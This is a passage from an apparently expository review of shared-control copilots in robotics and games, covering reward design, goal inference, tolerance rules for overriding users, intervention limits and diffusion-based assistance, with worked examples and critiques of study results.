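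Knox and Stone's results also depend on the assumption that the programmed reward defines the best behaviour and ratings serve only as guidance. That assumption doesn't hold in shared control. For their best method in 2010, they multiplied the weight on the ratings by 0.98 after each episode, which leaves about 13% of it after 100 episodes. This does no harm in Mountain Car, but if designers did the same with the drone's feedback, the copilot would end up with only the known term, which ignores where the camera points.

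The 2012 paper also let a trainer give ratings while the program was already learning from the programmed reward. The ratings had more influence in situations like those the trainer had recently rated, and their influence gradually faded without new feedback. Action biasing and control sharing again did better than SARSA(λ) alone, but the differences were not statistically significant with three runs per condition. One of the researchers also did the training.

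### Typing and reaching with eye gaze

Gao and colleagues' typing program uses feedback to choose actions, much as action biasing does. It starts from a default interface that gives each word a probability based on where the user seems to be looking. A second model, trained on the user's deletions, estimates the probability that the user will keep each word. The program multiplies the two:

π(u | x) ∝ p(r = 1 | x, u) · π̄(u | x)

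Here x is the image of the user's eyes, u is a word, r = 1 means the user keeps the word, and π̄ is the default interface. Suppose the default gives "the" a probability of 0.5 and "then" 0.3, but this user usually deletes "the" after looking at that spot, so the second model puts the probability of keeping each word at 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.10 and 0.27, so the program becomes more likely to type "then".

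Twelve people used a webcam to select words from eight buttons on a screen. Accuracy with the default interface fell during the session, possibly because people moved their heads or the light changed. The adaptive program kept its accuracy and did better than the default for 10 of the 12 people over 250 selections (p < 0.01). Users deleted a wrong word or kept a right one in 98.6% of selections, so each person gave about three or four misleading signals. Credit assignment is easy here because each deletion refers to the word just typed, whereas a pilot who presses a button after a 30-second flight gives the copilot far less information.

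Gao and colleagues also replayed handwriting samples from 60 people, using software to supply error-free deletions as feedback. A program trained on one writer recognised 99.5% of that writer's characters but at most 3.3% of those from three other writers. Feedback from one user may therefore be of little use in training a program for another.

Their last test involved one person with a brain implant. The adaptive program chose the right action 60.7% of the time over 300 steps, compared with 46.3% for the default interface. However, the default interface was tested on brain signals the person produced while using the adaptive program. This may favour the adaptive program, because people in the gaze study had adapted their input to the program they were using.

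The robot arm in Chen and colleagues' study has a harder credit assignment problem, because its user gives only one success or failure signal for a whole movement. Chen and colleagues solve this using skills that the arm practised before the user took over. Once the user marks an attempt as a success, the program can identify which switch the user wanted and work out the correct action for every step. It then does the same for the earlier failed attempts. One success signal can therefore supply hundreds of training examples, provided that the user kept trying for the same switch.

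In simulated tests, this relabelling of failures raised the success rate from 54% to 83% for flipping switches and from 55% to 79% for reaching bottles. A program that learned everything from the success signal, without earlier practice, never succeeded.

Twelve people then steered the simulated arm with their eyes for 50 attempts, which took 11 minutes. Chen and colleagues compared their adaptive interface with a fixed one trained on people's gaze as they watched videos of the arm. The two performed equally well at first, but the adaptive interface performed better after about 20 attempts. Over the session, it improved the success rate for most participants in both tasks (p < 0.05 in each). Chen and colleagues think people may look at a scene differently when steering than when watching, which recordings of passive viewing can't capture.

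### The effort of giving feedback

A user who makes fifty attempts in 11 minutes has to give a judgement about every 13 seconds while also steering the arm. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-critic Reinforcement Learning With Simultaneous Human Control And Feedback*, describe their work as a first study of how different people steer and give feedback at the same time. Artificial limbs were one reason for the study. They note that these limbs have more and more motors to control, while the user can produce only a few clean signals. The user can't move the limb with any signal reserved for feedback.

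Gao and colleagues' typing program has the same limitation. It needs a way to delete words that doesn't depend on the program itself, such as a button or a device that the user operates by sipping and puffing air. They suggest that a later version could detect disapproval from facial expressions or brain activity, which would spare the user the extra action but add another source of error.

Anand and Saisubramanian try to reduce the user's effort by asking fewer and better questions. Their program groups similar situations and asks more often about groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It also chooses the format of each question, such as approval, correction or comparison, based on how much information the answer is likely to provide, how much effort it takes the person, and how likely the person is to answer. For example, a robot might ask for a detailed correction near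 a vase and a simple yes or no elsewhere. They tested this only in simulation. They also assume that the program already knows which formats the person prefers and that answers are accurate and immediate, though someone landing a drone could hardly answer at once.

The 2026 study *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* uses simulated human actions during training, which spares real users the effort and lets the program practise for as many episodes as it needs. However, a real user may steer differently from the simulation.

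## Learning action values and reading the user's intent

A copilot that receives rewards still has to learn which actions lead to them. Reddy and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience, and adapted it so the program could learn while a person steers.

### One flight, step by step

In Lunar Lander, the copilot reads eight numbers at every step: the lander's position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, and whether each leg is touching the ground. It also reads the pilot's command, which combines steering (left, right or off) with the main engine (on or off). It joins the two into one input:

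s̃ = [s, aʰ]

Here s is the sensor reading and aʰ is the user's command (the h stands for human). A small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each turns this input into an action value for each of the six available actions.

The copilot executes the action most similar to the pilot's command among those that are nearly as good as the best one. It then stores the step as a transition, which consists of the input s̃, the executed action a, the reward r and the next input s̃′. The reward is R_general + R_feedback, and the feedback term is zero until the last step.

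After each flight, the program trains the network on small random batches of stored transitions from that flight and earlier ones. This technique, called experience replay, reuses each human flight many times. It also mixes moments from different flights, which helps because neighbouring frames of a single flight are nearly identical.

### The update target

For each transition in a batch, the program computes a target, y, which is an improved estimate of the action's value:

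y = r + γ · Q̂(s̃′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest Q(s̃′, a′)

Q is the current network, Q̂ is an older copy of it called the target network, and γ is the discount factor. The program uses the current network to pick the best next action, a\*, and the target network to estimate that action's value. It then adjusts the current network's weights to reduce the squared difference between y and Q(s̃, a). No step follows a landing, so y is just the reward in that case.

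In an invented example, the lander touches down at the right site and earns 100 points for success minus 1 for tilt, so the target for that last action is 99. One step earlier, the reward is −1 and the older copy of the network estimates the best next action's value at 90, so with γ = 0.99 the target is −1 + 0.99 × 90 = 88.1. If the network's current estimate for that earlier action is 60, the update raises it towards 88.1. Over many updates, the reward for a good landing raises the values of earlier and earlier actions. A burst of the side thruster at step 60 can gain value even if that flight fails, provided it leads to a position from which other flights have landed well.

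The program computes the targets with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes only every so many steps. This keeps the targets steady, because every update would shift them if they came from the current network.

Using two networks also reduces a bias towards high estimates. If two actions are both worth 50 but the network estimates them at 45 and 55, taking the higher estimate gives 55, and errors of this kind always push the target up. In double Q-learning, one network picks the action and the other values it, so an action that looks best because of an error often gets a value closer to its true one, such as 51. The correction is partial here because the older copy shares many of the current network's errors.

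### Waiting for the flight to end

Each step in Lunar Lander lasts 20 milliseconds. The usual deep Q-network, or DQN, updates its weights after every step, and Reddy and colleagues found that this can make the game lag. A pilot who sees the lander tilt late will correct it late, so the copilot would learn from commands distorted by the lag. The researchers therefore used neural fitted Q-iteration, which updates the weights only between flights. The copilot can't unlearn a mistake until the flight ends, but flights last at most 20 seconds.

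Q-learning also suits shared control because it is off-policy, so it can learn the value of good actions while something else decides which actions to execute. The copilot needs this because it often carries out the pilot's command instead of the action with the highest value. On-policy algorithms learn from actions chosen by the policy they are improving. In their April 2018 article, Reddy and colleagues write that TRPO, a popular on-policy algorithm, gives no guarantee about how often it will ignore the user, and that on-policy algorithms tend to need more practice than people can provide.

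Both problems matter less when no person takes part in training. Sha and colleagues can train their copilot with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, because their simulated pilot supplies as many practice runs as PPO needs.

In shared control, the Q-learning target can overestimate an action's value because it assumes the copilot will take the best action in the next situation, when the copilot may instead execute a somewhat worse command from the pilot. For example, a fast descent is safe if the main engine fires at the last moment, so the network may give the descent a high value even when this pilot tends to fire too late. The copilot overrules commands that are much worse than the best action, which limits the loss at each step, but small losses can add up during a descent.

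### Action values without a feedback formula

The program never estimates R_feedback. The network learns the value of the two reward terms added together, and its output doesn't show how much comes from each. An action value of 60 could mean a guaranteed success worth 100 points minus 40 points of penalties, or a 70% chance of the same success minus 10 points of penalties. Designers therefore can't use the network to find out what the pilot likes, though they could if they had fitted a model of the missing reward. If they change the tilt penalty, they have to train the network again.

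The network can still adapt to what the pilot wants because its input includes the pilot's command. When a lander is halfway between two possible sites, its sensor readings are the same whichever one the pilot wants, so a network without the command would have to give "steer left" the same value in both cases. With the command included, the network can distinguish them. In past flights, steering left led to the success reward more often after a left press than after a right press, so the network learns to give "steer left" a higher value when the pilot presses left.

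Nobody has to specify in advance what a command means, which is useful because people invent their own signals. In Chen and colleagues' eye-gaze study, some participants looked straight at the target, but others looked at distant parts of the screen to indicate their target, or exaggerated their gaze to correct the arm. An interface designed for people who look directly at their target would misinterpret the second group's gaze. Chen and colleagues' interface learned each person's style from the success signals.

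The next input, s̃′, contains the pilot's next command, so the targets also depend on how the pilot reacts to the copilot. Reddy and colleagues therefore treat the user as part of the environment. This makes the environment unstable, because people change how they steer as they get used to the assistance, while the stored transitions still reflect their old habits. Reddy and colleagues list this mutual adaptation among the open problems.

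### Practice without a pilot

The copilot needs many flights to learn what the pilot's commands mean. In simulation, it trained for 236 episodes with LaggyPilot, the slow-reacting simulated pilot, while each human participant flew only 30 episodes with a pretrained copilot.

During pretraining in Lunar Lander, the command input is always "do nothing", so the network can learn how engine bursts affect speed and tilt but not what a left press means. In a simulated test, a copilot that flew alone for 742 episodes had mostly learned to avoid crashing or leaving the screen. It did one or the other in about 16% of episodes and landed at the right site in under 3%. Fine-tuning continues the same algorithm from these weights with a person giving commands, so the network learns how commands relate to landing sites.

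The pilot's own skill can also help while the copilot's action values are still poor. Reddy and colleagues explain that if the copilot tolerates fairly poor commands, the pair should start out flying at least as well as the pilot does alone. A copilot that ignored the pilot at this stage would fly almost at random.

### Inferring a goal from a list

When the designers know the possible goals, the copilot can infer the goal explicitly and give the network its estimate, ĝ, in place of the raw command. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. Reddy and colleagues tried two ways to obtain ĝ.

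One method infers the user's goal using Bayes' rule and a maximum-entropy model of the user. The model has the same form as the Boltzmann model described earlier, but it scores each command by its action value, so the probability that a user with goal g gives command a in state s is proportional to exp(Q_g(s, a)). To obtain Q_g, the researchers train a separate network that is given the goal and is, in effect, an autopilot. The model therefore describes a user who flies like that autopilot but makes random mistakes.

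Suppose that there are two landing sites, each with probability 0.5, and that the pilot can press only left or right. A pilot who wants the left site presses left with probability 0.8, and a pilot who wants the right site does so with probability 0.3. After one left press, the belief in the left site is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

A second left press starts from 0.73 and raises the belief to about 0.88.

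Suppose the pilot wants the right site, but the lander is tipping over to the right, and the pilot taps left four times to level it. The copilot counts each tap as evidence for the left site, and its belief in that site rises to 0.98. The pilot then needs four right presses to bring that belief below one half. Meanwhile, the lander may have drifted towards the wrong flags.

The mistake comes from using the same probabilities whether or not the lander is tilted. A better model would give the left tap the same probability, such as 0.8, under both goals when the lander is tipping right. The taps would then carry no information about the site, so the belief would stay at 0.5. The maximum-entropy model can do this because levelling a dangerous tilt has a high value wherever the pilot wants to land. It would still misinterpret the taps of a nervous pilot who corrects tilts that an autopilot would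 leave alone.

A network that receives raw commands needs no such model, since it can learn from the rewards that a left press on a tilted lander is weak evidence of the intended landing site, provided it sees enough flights with tilts. But it receives only the current command, so it cannot directly tell a second left press from a first, and in this example it would have only the evidence that gives 0.73. The sensor reading does preserve some of the history. After a drone pilot turns the camera towards the door and releases the keys, the drone's heading still reflects that choice. Reddy and colleagues write that inferring intent will need memory in general, but in their tasks a network without memory worked better than one with it.

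Their other way to infer the goal is the recurrent network trained on unassisted flights, an LSTM (long short-term memory) that carries a running summary from one step to the next. Its training data may not match assisted flights, because the drone pilots gave commands at a steady rate when flying alone but mostly at the start when they had a copilot.

### What the simulated comparison showed

Reddy and colleagues compared the three kinds of input with LaggyPilot in Lunar Lander, using ten random seeds for each success rate. Both kinds of goal inference did better than raw commands, and Bayesian inference did best, though the size of the benefit depended on the tolerance for the pilot's mistakes. Reddy and colleagues recommend Bayesian inference when a roughly correct user model is available, and supervised prediction when the goals are known but the user's behaviour is not.

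LaggyPilot is a favourable case for the Bayesian method because it flies optimally apart from its slow reactions, so the maximum-entropy model is wrong only about the delay. That error can still make the copilot far too confident. Each decision lasts 6.7 steps on average, and in the two-site example seven left presses in a row would raise the belief in the left site to 0.999, even if the pilot had made only one decision. This may have done little harm in 2018, because the copilot used only the most likely goal and would also have picked the left site at a belief of 0.73. Using only the most likely goal also meant that the copilot could not hold back when the evidence was weak. Two systems from 2025 and 2026 let the copilot respond to how certain the inference is.

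### ARAS: helping only above a confidence threshold

*Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input* (2025) introduces ARAS, which moves a robot arm for people who can give only three signals: left, right and neutral. The arm has seven actions, so ARAS must decide by itself when to move forward or back and when to grasp or release.

A camera above the table finds the objects and bins, which become the possible goals. ARAS applies Bayes' rule to the last four steps and accepts a goal only if its probability reaches 0.8. In the two-site example, it would wait after one left press (0.73) and accept the left site after two (0.88). Once it has a goal, it removes the other objects from the image it passes to a deep Q-network. Below the threshold, it mainly follows and corrects the user's input, or holds still.

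The four-step window helps when users change their minds. If someone presses left ten times and then wants the site on the right, a copilot that uses every press needs eight right presses before it favours that site. A copilot that starts from equal probabilities and uses only the last four presses gives that site a probability of 0.94 after three right presses. However, it also discards good evidence just as quickly.

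The researchers trained ARAS for 50,000 simulated episodes, with software acting as the user. They compared it with Javdani and colleagues' hindsight optimization and with a deep Q-network that received the user's signals and the unprocessed image. In each episode, the arm had to put one of three mugs into one of three bins.

| When the simulated user changed goals | Hindsight optimization | Deep Q-network | ARAS |
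|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 85.8% | 88.4% | 99.8% |
| While picking up the mug | 65.8% | 95.4% | 96.6% |
| While moving to the bin | 84.8% | 89.4% | 99.4% |
| In both phases | 69.4% | 95.8% | 97.8% |

The plain deep Q-network is the closest of these to the raw-command copilot of 2018. ARAS beat it by about 11 percentage points when the user kept to one goal, but by only one or two when the user changed mugs. Oddly, the plain network succeeded more often when the user changed mugs than when they kept to one goal. The paper doesn't explain this, so it is risky to credit explicit goal inference with all of ARAS's advantage.

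Another weakness of ARAS is that it rewards the copilot for approaching the goal it has inferred. If the inference is wrong, the copilot earns reward for reaching towards the wrong mug, and only the larger reward for completing the task can correct this.

In the user study, 23 healthy people moved cups with a real robot arm. Each made 30 attempts with full keyboard control, 30 with ARAS and 30 by giving spoken instructions to a supposedly autonomous robot that a hidden professional was steering. Success rates were 86.5%, 92.9% and 95.6%. The difference between the keyboard and ARAS was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), but participants gave significantly fewer commands with ARAS and finished significantly sooner. The cups and bins stayed in the same places in every trial, and each cup had a set bin, so the study did not repeat the simulation's test of changing goals. It also did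 not include anyone with paralysis, for whom the researchers designed the system.

### BRACE: training the belief and the assistance together

ARAS treats a belief of 0.79 as no goal and a belief of 0.81 as a definite one. BRACE, the system in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), instead uses the probability of every goal to set how much it helps. It blends the user's action with that of an expert, a separate program that can reach goals. At every step, a network sets the expert's weight, w, from these probabilities, the current state and the distance to obstacles.

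The user model in BRACE compares the direction and strength of each command with those of the ideal command for each goal. The researchers calibrated it on 1,968 recorded cursor paths with known goals. On 194 other paths, it picked the right goal 74.6% of the time a quarter of the way along and 91.2% of the time halfway along.

The researchers found that accurate probabilities alone did not lead to well-timed help. The controller sometimes backed off in a narrow passage, where the user needed it most, or helped too strongly before the goal was clear. They therefore trained the inference part and the controller together. The inference part first learned from labelled paths. Then the reward from the whole task was also used to adjust it, with gradually increasing weight. This made beliefs that led to collisions or slow runs less likely.

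In a comparison of training methods, BRACE succeeded 81.5% of the time when its inference part was frozen after the first stage. Training both parts together from scratch raised this to 90.7%, and starting from a pretrained inference part raised it to as much as 94.9%. However, when training adjusts the system's belief about the user's goal to improve the outcome, that belief is no longer purely an estimate of what the user wants. This matters because BRACE shows users the inferred goal on a screen.

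BRACE's programmed reward includes the term 2 × log p, where p is the probability BRACE assigns to the user's true goal. This term subtracts about 1.4 points per step when p = 0.5 and about 0.2 when p = 0.9. Training uses simulated users whose movements are modelled on 798 recorded cursor paths, and software can compute the term because their goals are known. A real user would have to reveal the goal at every step to supply the same reward.

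Twelve people tested BRACE by using a game controller to move a cursor past obstacles, in 4,320 trials across five conditions. They reached the target in 72.1% of trials without help, 89.8% with Reddy and colleagues' 2018 method, and 92.5% with IDA, which takes over only when it rates the expert's action above the user's. With BRACE they reached it in 98.3% of trials and took 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 seconds with the 2018 method. The 36.3% improvement over unassisted control given in the abstract is relative, and the absolute gain is 26 percentage points. In a simulated pick-and-place task with three similar bins, BRACE succeeded 86% of the time and the 2018 method 74%.

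These results show that a copilot can do better with explicit goals. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the way BRACE infers intent, because BRACE also has a list of goals and an expert, and the 2018 method is meant to work without either.

BRACE helped little at the start of a trial, when w averaged 0.28, and more later, when it averaged 0.74. The researchers also prove that the best amount of help falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, assuming that extra help is worth more for the true goal than for the average goal. This assumption holds when the targets lie in different directions, but not for the drone's flight to the pad, which is useful under every goal. A copilot that held back until it knew the object would therefore withhold safe help during that flight.

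### Goals that are not on a list

ARAS and BRACE can only help users pursue goals that the system has listed, a restriction that raw commands avoid. Raw commands have limits too. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) classes reward-trained copilots as implicit goal inference, and warns that methods that assist one action at a time may work poorly on tasks unlike those in their training.

Some recent systems infer goals with a vision-language model, a large pretrained network that takes in images and text. One of them, CASPER, uses a person's steering to propose a skill and an object, such as picking up a particular cup. Once the user confirms, the robot carries out the skill alone, so control is no longer shared during that part of the task. According to *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), the model's top-ranked guess also often switches between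 candidates, and an arm that followed each new guess would keep changing direction even when the user's goal had not changed.

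## Dividing control between user and copilot, and results in trials

Once the network has learned action values, the copilot must decide at every step whether to execute the pilot's command. Reddy and colleagues avoid having the copilot always take the highest-valued action and use the command only as a sensor reading, because people steer by watching what their commands do. A pilot whose key presses have no visible effect starts to give worse commands, and the copilot can infer less from them about where the pilot wants to go. Some pilots also fly well already and need only small corrections.

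The rule for dividing control draws on parallel autonomy, a method for semi-autonomous driving that changes the driver's steering only as much as needed for a safe path. That method requires information about where the edges of the road are and how other cars behave. The copilot uses its learned action values instead.

### The tolerance rule

The copilot first subtracts the lowest action value from all the others. It then keeps every action whose adjusted value, Q′, is at least a fraction (1 − α) of the best one:

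Q′(s̃, a) ≥ (1 − α) · Q′(s̃, a\*), where Q′(s̃, a) = Q(s̃, a) − min Q(s̃, a′)

The copilot executes the action most similar to the pilot's command, choosing only from actions that meet a tolerance, α. This number, from 0 to 1, sets how much worse than the best action a command can be and still be executed.

The table applies the rule to four actions with invented values. The lowest value is −10, so the copilot adds 10 to each.

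| Action | Value | Adjusted value | Passes at α = 0.3 (needs 7) | Passes at α = 0.85 (needs 1.5) | Passes at α = 1 (needs 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's command | −8 | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second action | −2 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third action | 0 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth action | −10 | 0 | No | No | Yes |

At α = 0, the copilot allows only the best action. At α = 0.3, it overrides the pilot's command and executes the second or third action, whichever is more similar to the command. At α = 0.85, it executes the command. At α = 1, it allows every action, so it would execute even the fourth action if the pilot asked for it.

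The subtraction keeps the rule usable when all the values are negative. Without it, if the best action were worth −1, the threshold at α = 0.3 would be −0.7, and even the best action would fail. Multiplying all the action values by ten, or adding a constant to them, also doesn't change the rule's result.

Changing only the worst value can change the copilot's decision. Suppose the fourth action is worth −1000 instead of −10, because it would fly the robot into a wall. The adjusted values become 992, 998, 1000 and 0, and the threshold at α = 0.3 is 700. The first three actions all pass, so the copilot executes the command it overrode before, even though that command is no better and the better actions are still available. To block it, a designer would have to set α below 0.008.

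One catastrophic option therefore makes the test easier for all the others to pass. In a task with a large crash penalty, the copilot may allow more moderate mistakes just when one wrong move would cause a crash. Raising the penalty to make the copilot more careful could therefore make it correct the user less.

The rule is too strict when the available actions have nearly equal values. If the pilot's command is worth 50.1 and the other actions are worth 50.2, 50.3 and 50.0, only the action worth 50.3 passes at α = 0.3. The copilot then overrides the pilot for a gain of only 0.2. Participants in Lunar Lander found their copilot somewhat inconsistent. A threshold that moves with the worst available option might explain this, though Reddy and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

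The copilot measures similarity by counting how many parts of two actions match, such as the steering and the main engine in Lunar Lander. If the pilot steers left with the engine off while falling too fast, "left, engine on" matches one part and "right, engine on" matches neither. If only those two actions pass, the copilot picks the first, which keeps the pilot's steering and adds thrust. The count treats every mismatch alike, so for a pilot who wants to go left, steering right counts as no worse than not steering at all.

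### Copilots with simulated pilots

Reddy and colleagues first tested the rule in Lunar Lander with the slow-reacting LaggyPilot, the error-prone NoisyPilot, and SensorPilot, which only signals the direction of the landing site.

| Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaggyPilot | 15.0% | 28.7% | 75.0% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
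| NoisyPilot | 15.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% | 16.0% | 0.5 |
| SensorPilot | 0% | 6.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 0.2 |

An optimal pilot that knows where the site is lands there in 72% of episodes and crashes in 3%. Measured against that pilot, the copilot closed about 78% of LaggyPilot's gap in crashes but only 24% of its gap in successes. In just over half of their joint episodes, the lander avoided crashing but came to rest in the wrong place or ran out of time. A likely reason the copilot was much better at preventing crashes than at reaching the right site is that the known reward term is dense and the feedback about the site is sparse.

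The best tolerance, α, depended on the pilot. In a separate test that added intermediate rewards to help SensorPilot, the best α was 0 for SensorPilot and about 0.5 for the other two pilots. With α = 0, the copilot still receives the pilot's command as an input, so SensorPilot can show it where to go, but the copilot never executes a command just because the pilot gave it. This suits SensorPilot, which ignores gravity. A designer therefore needs some idea of how a user will err before choosing α.

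Reddy and colleagues expected a copilot to do best with the kind of pilot it had trained with. To check this, they paired each copilot with every pilot for 100 episodes. "None" is a pilot that never gives a command.

| Copilot trained with | Success with None | Success with SensorPilot | Success with LaggyPilot | Success with NoisyPilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| SensorPilot | 18% | 46% | 31% | 23% |
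| LaggyPilot | 0% | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| NoisyPilot | 10% | 10% | 38% | 21% |

Only SensorPilot clearly did best with its own copilot, succeeding 46% of the time compared with at most 10% with any other. LaggyPilot did best with NoisyPilot's copilot, and NoisyPilot did slightly better with either of the other pilots' copilots than with its own. With 100 episodes per pairing, differences of 2 or 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues suggest that SensorPilot is a special case because it signals a goal, whereas the other two are imperfect versions of an optimal pilot.

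The copilot trained with SensorPilot did as well with LaggyPilot and NoisyPilot as the copilots trained with those pilots, so the table is weak evidence that copilots adapt to individual pilots. The results may instead mean that training with a pilot that gives clear signals prepares a copilot well to help others.

SensorPilot's 46% is also hard to reconcile with the 6% in the previous table. Reddy and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it might come from the intermediate rewards they added for this pilot in the tolerance test.

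### Twelve people in a game and four with a drone

The Lunar Lander study had 12 participants with an average age of 24. Each practised for 20 episodes, then flew 30 alone and 30 with a copilot, in an order that varied between people so that practice would not favour one condition. The researchers set α at 0.6, chosen by eye to suit the game's difficulty and an average player's skill. They also strengthened the lander's legs because the original game was too hard for people.

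When the pilot pressed no keys, α dropped to 0 and the copilot flew by itself. A pilot who wanted the lander to do nothing had to press an extra key, and the copilot then evaluated "do nothing" at α = 0.6 like any other command. Without the extra key, the copilot could not have distinguished a pilot who wanted to drift from one who had let go of the keys.

Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot (p < 0.0001 for both effects across the group). They also descended smoothly and gradually with the copilot, whereas alone they flew winding paths with sudden drops.

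In the drone study, four people flew 20 trials alone and 20 with a copilot, after two practice flights. α was 1 while the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise. At α = 1 the pilot's command always passes unchanged, so the copilot could not correct anything while a key was down. Taking turns in this way worked because pilots could turn the camera towards the object and then release the keys. But a pilot who held the forward key could fly the drone out of bounds, however low the value of that action was.

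People flying the drone alone seldom reached the pad, but they reached it consistently with the copilot. The increase in successes and the decrease in crashes were both statistically significant (p < 0.01). Reddy and colleagues caution that four participants is a small sample.

In both studies, pilot-copilot pairs succeeded significantly more often than the copilot did alone, but they also crashed significantly more often (p < 0.01 for every participant). A copilot flying alone always takes the action it rates highest, and it can learn not to crash even if it never learns where to land. To reach the right site, it has to act on the pilot's commands, some of which are dangerous. The known reward term does not protect against these commands, because it only shapes the action values and the tolerance rule lets users depart from the highest-rated action.

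### The split itself went untested

These comparisons show that a copilot trained on both reward terms helps, but not that splitting the reward helps, because no experiment in the main text removes either term. Every comparison instead changes who is flying. The copilot that flew alone was also trained on both terms and differed only in having no pilot. On the project's website, Reddy, Dragan and Levine add videos and mention users' ratings but present no experiment that removes a term.

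A direct test would train one copilot on R_general alone, another on R_feedback alone and a third on the sum, with the same pilots and the same number of flights. If the feedback-only copilot eventually matched the one trained on the sum, the known term would only have saved training time, but if it never did, the known term would have improved the copilot in a way that feedback alone could not. The copilot trained on R_general alone would show how much assistance people could get without giving any feedback. Reddy and colleagues' reasons for the split are plausible, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

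### Limiting how often the copilot intervenes

Reddy and colleagues had to choose α by judgement, and a value such as 0.6 means little to the person at the controls. Tan and colleagues make this criticism and add two more. Designers have to write a new similarity function for each task, and comparing action values one by one is difficult when actions are continuous, as with an engine that can run at any power. Their alternative is to limit how often the copilot may override the user. (Schaff and Walter's copilot does the reverse, minimising its corrections while keeping the return above a threshold.)

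Tan and colleagues' first method gives the copilot a budget of interventions per episode. The remaining budget is part of the copilot's input, so it can learn to save interventions for dangerous moments. With a budget of 50, it can change 50 commands, and after that the pilot's commands all go through. If the copilot tries to intervene anyway, it loses λ points during training. This strict limit protects the user's control, but the copilot can't prevent the lander from crashing if the pilot makes a fatal mistake after the budget is used up.

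The penalty method takes λ points from the copilot for every override and has no such cap. In the earlier example, replacing the command (−8) with the best action (0) gains 8 points, so the copilot would override if λ = 2 but not if λ = 10. The decision is the same whether the worst action is worth −10 or −1000, so this method avoids the flaw in the tolerance rule. Its own flaw is that λ is measured in points, so designers who double all the rewards must double λ too. The copilot also has no reason to stay close to the command once it overrides, since it loses as many points for a small change as for a complete reversal.

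Tan and colleagues illustrate the effect of λ in a small grid world where reaching the goal earns 10 points and stepping into water loses 10. When the penalty λ is high, the copilot intervenes only if the person is about to walk into the water. As λ falls, the copilot also steers the person towards the goal.

A third method adjusts λ automatically. The user names an acceptable rate of interventions, c′, and after each step the program updates the penalty:

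λ ← λ − η(c′ − I)

I is 1 if the copilot intervened and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. With c′ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, each intervention raises λ by 0.009 and each step without one lowers it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when the copilot intervenes in one step out of ten.

Tan and colleagues tested the methods with four simulated pilots in Lunar Lander and a noisy one in the platform game *Super Mario Bros.* For each setting, they trained ten copilots and tested each over 100 episodes. The penalty method did best, and in almost all cases it earned a higher return than the 2018 rule at the same rate of interventions. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it came close to the best possible return while overriding 21% of actions. The budget method did about as well as the 2018 rule with most pilots but very poorly with the slow-reacting one, whose long episodes used up the budget.

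The automatic method tended to intervene often whatever rate the researchers requested, even 0 or 0.1. Tan and colleagues present a setting of 0.1 as a way for users to limit their loss of control to 10% of the time, but their results don't support this. The copilot still intervenes when the gain from doing so exceeds the penalty.

Most interventions by the penalty copilot came at sensible moments, when the lander was falling fast or tilting steeply. The copilot that used the 2018 rule also intervened above the pad, where the simulated pilot was doing nothing and there was little to correct. But no people took part in any of these tests. Tan and colleagues treat fewer interventions as a proxy for a better experience, which is reasonable but unproven. One unwanted override just before landing may annoy a pilot more than twenty small ones on the way down. Each Lunar Lander copilot also trained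 for a million frames, which is more than five hours of play at normal speed, and few users would be willing to play that long.

### Diffusion copilots: demonstrations in place of rewards

A copilot can also learn without any reward of its own. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue that task-specific rewards are hard to write and that copilots trained with simulated users may not suit real ones. Their copilot learns from recordings of the task done well, with the goal removed from each.

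It uses a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating images. In training, a program adds random noise to recorded actions and the network learns to predict that noise, given the state of the robot. The network can then start from pure noise and remove it in small steps until it arrives at an action that a demonstrator might have taken in that state. An action produced this way would ignore the user, so the copilot starts from the user's command and adds only some noise before removing it:

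noisy command = √ā · command + √(1 − ā) · noise

The quantity ā falls from near 1 to near 0 as the copilot adds more noise. At ā = 0.64, for example, a thrust command of 0.5 with a noise value of −0.2 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. The network then moves the thrust towards the thrust values in the recordings.

The designer chooses what fraction of the noising steps to apply. It works much like α, except that raising it gives the copilot more control instead of less. At 0 the user's command goes through unchanged, and at 1 the copilot ignores it. In a task with two possible goals, a copilot with a fraction near 1 went to each about half the time, even though the pilot always wanted the left one. In most of the tests, success rose with the fraction up to a point and then fell as the copilot stopped following the pilot.

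In Lunar Lander, with the fraction at 0.4, the copilot raised the success rate of a simulated pilot with slow reactions from 21% to 75% and cut its crash rate from 77% to 10%. In 2018, a pilot with the same probability of repeating its last action had reached 29% success with a copilot. The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because Yoneda and colleagues used a version of the game with continuous thrust, and their copilot learned from an expert program that had trained for 3 million steps.

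That expert trained on a reward and knew where the goal was, so the experiments still relied on a written reward, but at an earlier stage than the copilot's own training. Recordings of skilled people could replace the expert where nobody can write such a reward. Demonstrations from either source have to include the outcomes that users will want, because a diffusion copilot will tend to steer a user away from anything the demonstrators never did. It also avoids collisions only to the extent that the demonstrators did, since there is no known reward term to penalise collisions.

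The copilot also acts when the pilot gives no commands. In a task where a robot arm pushes a block into one of two zones, such a pilot would normally run out of time. With the copilot, the block ended up in the correct zone 41% of the time and in the wrong one 53% of the time.

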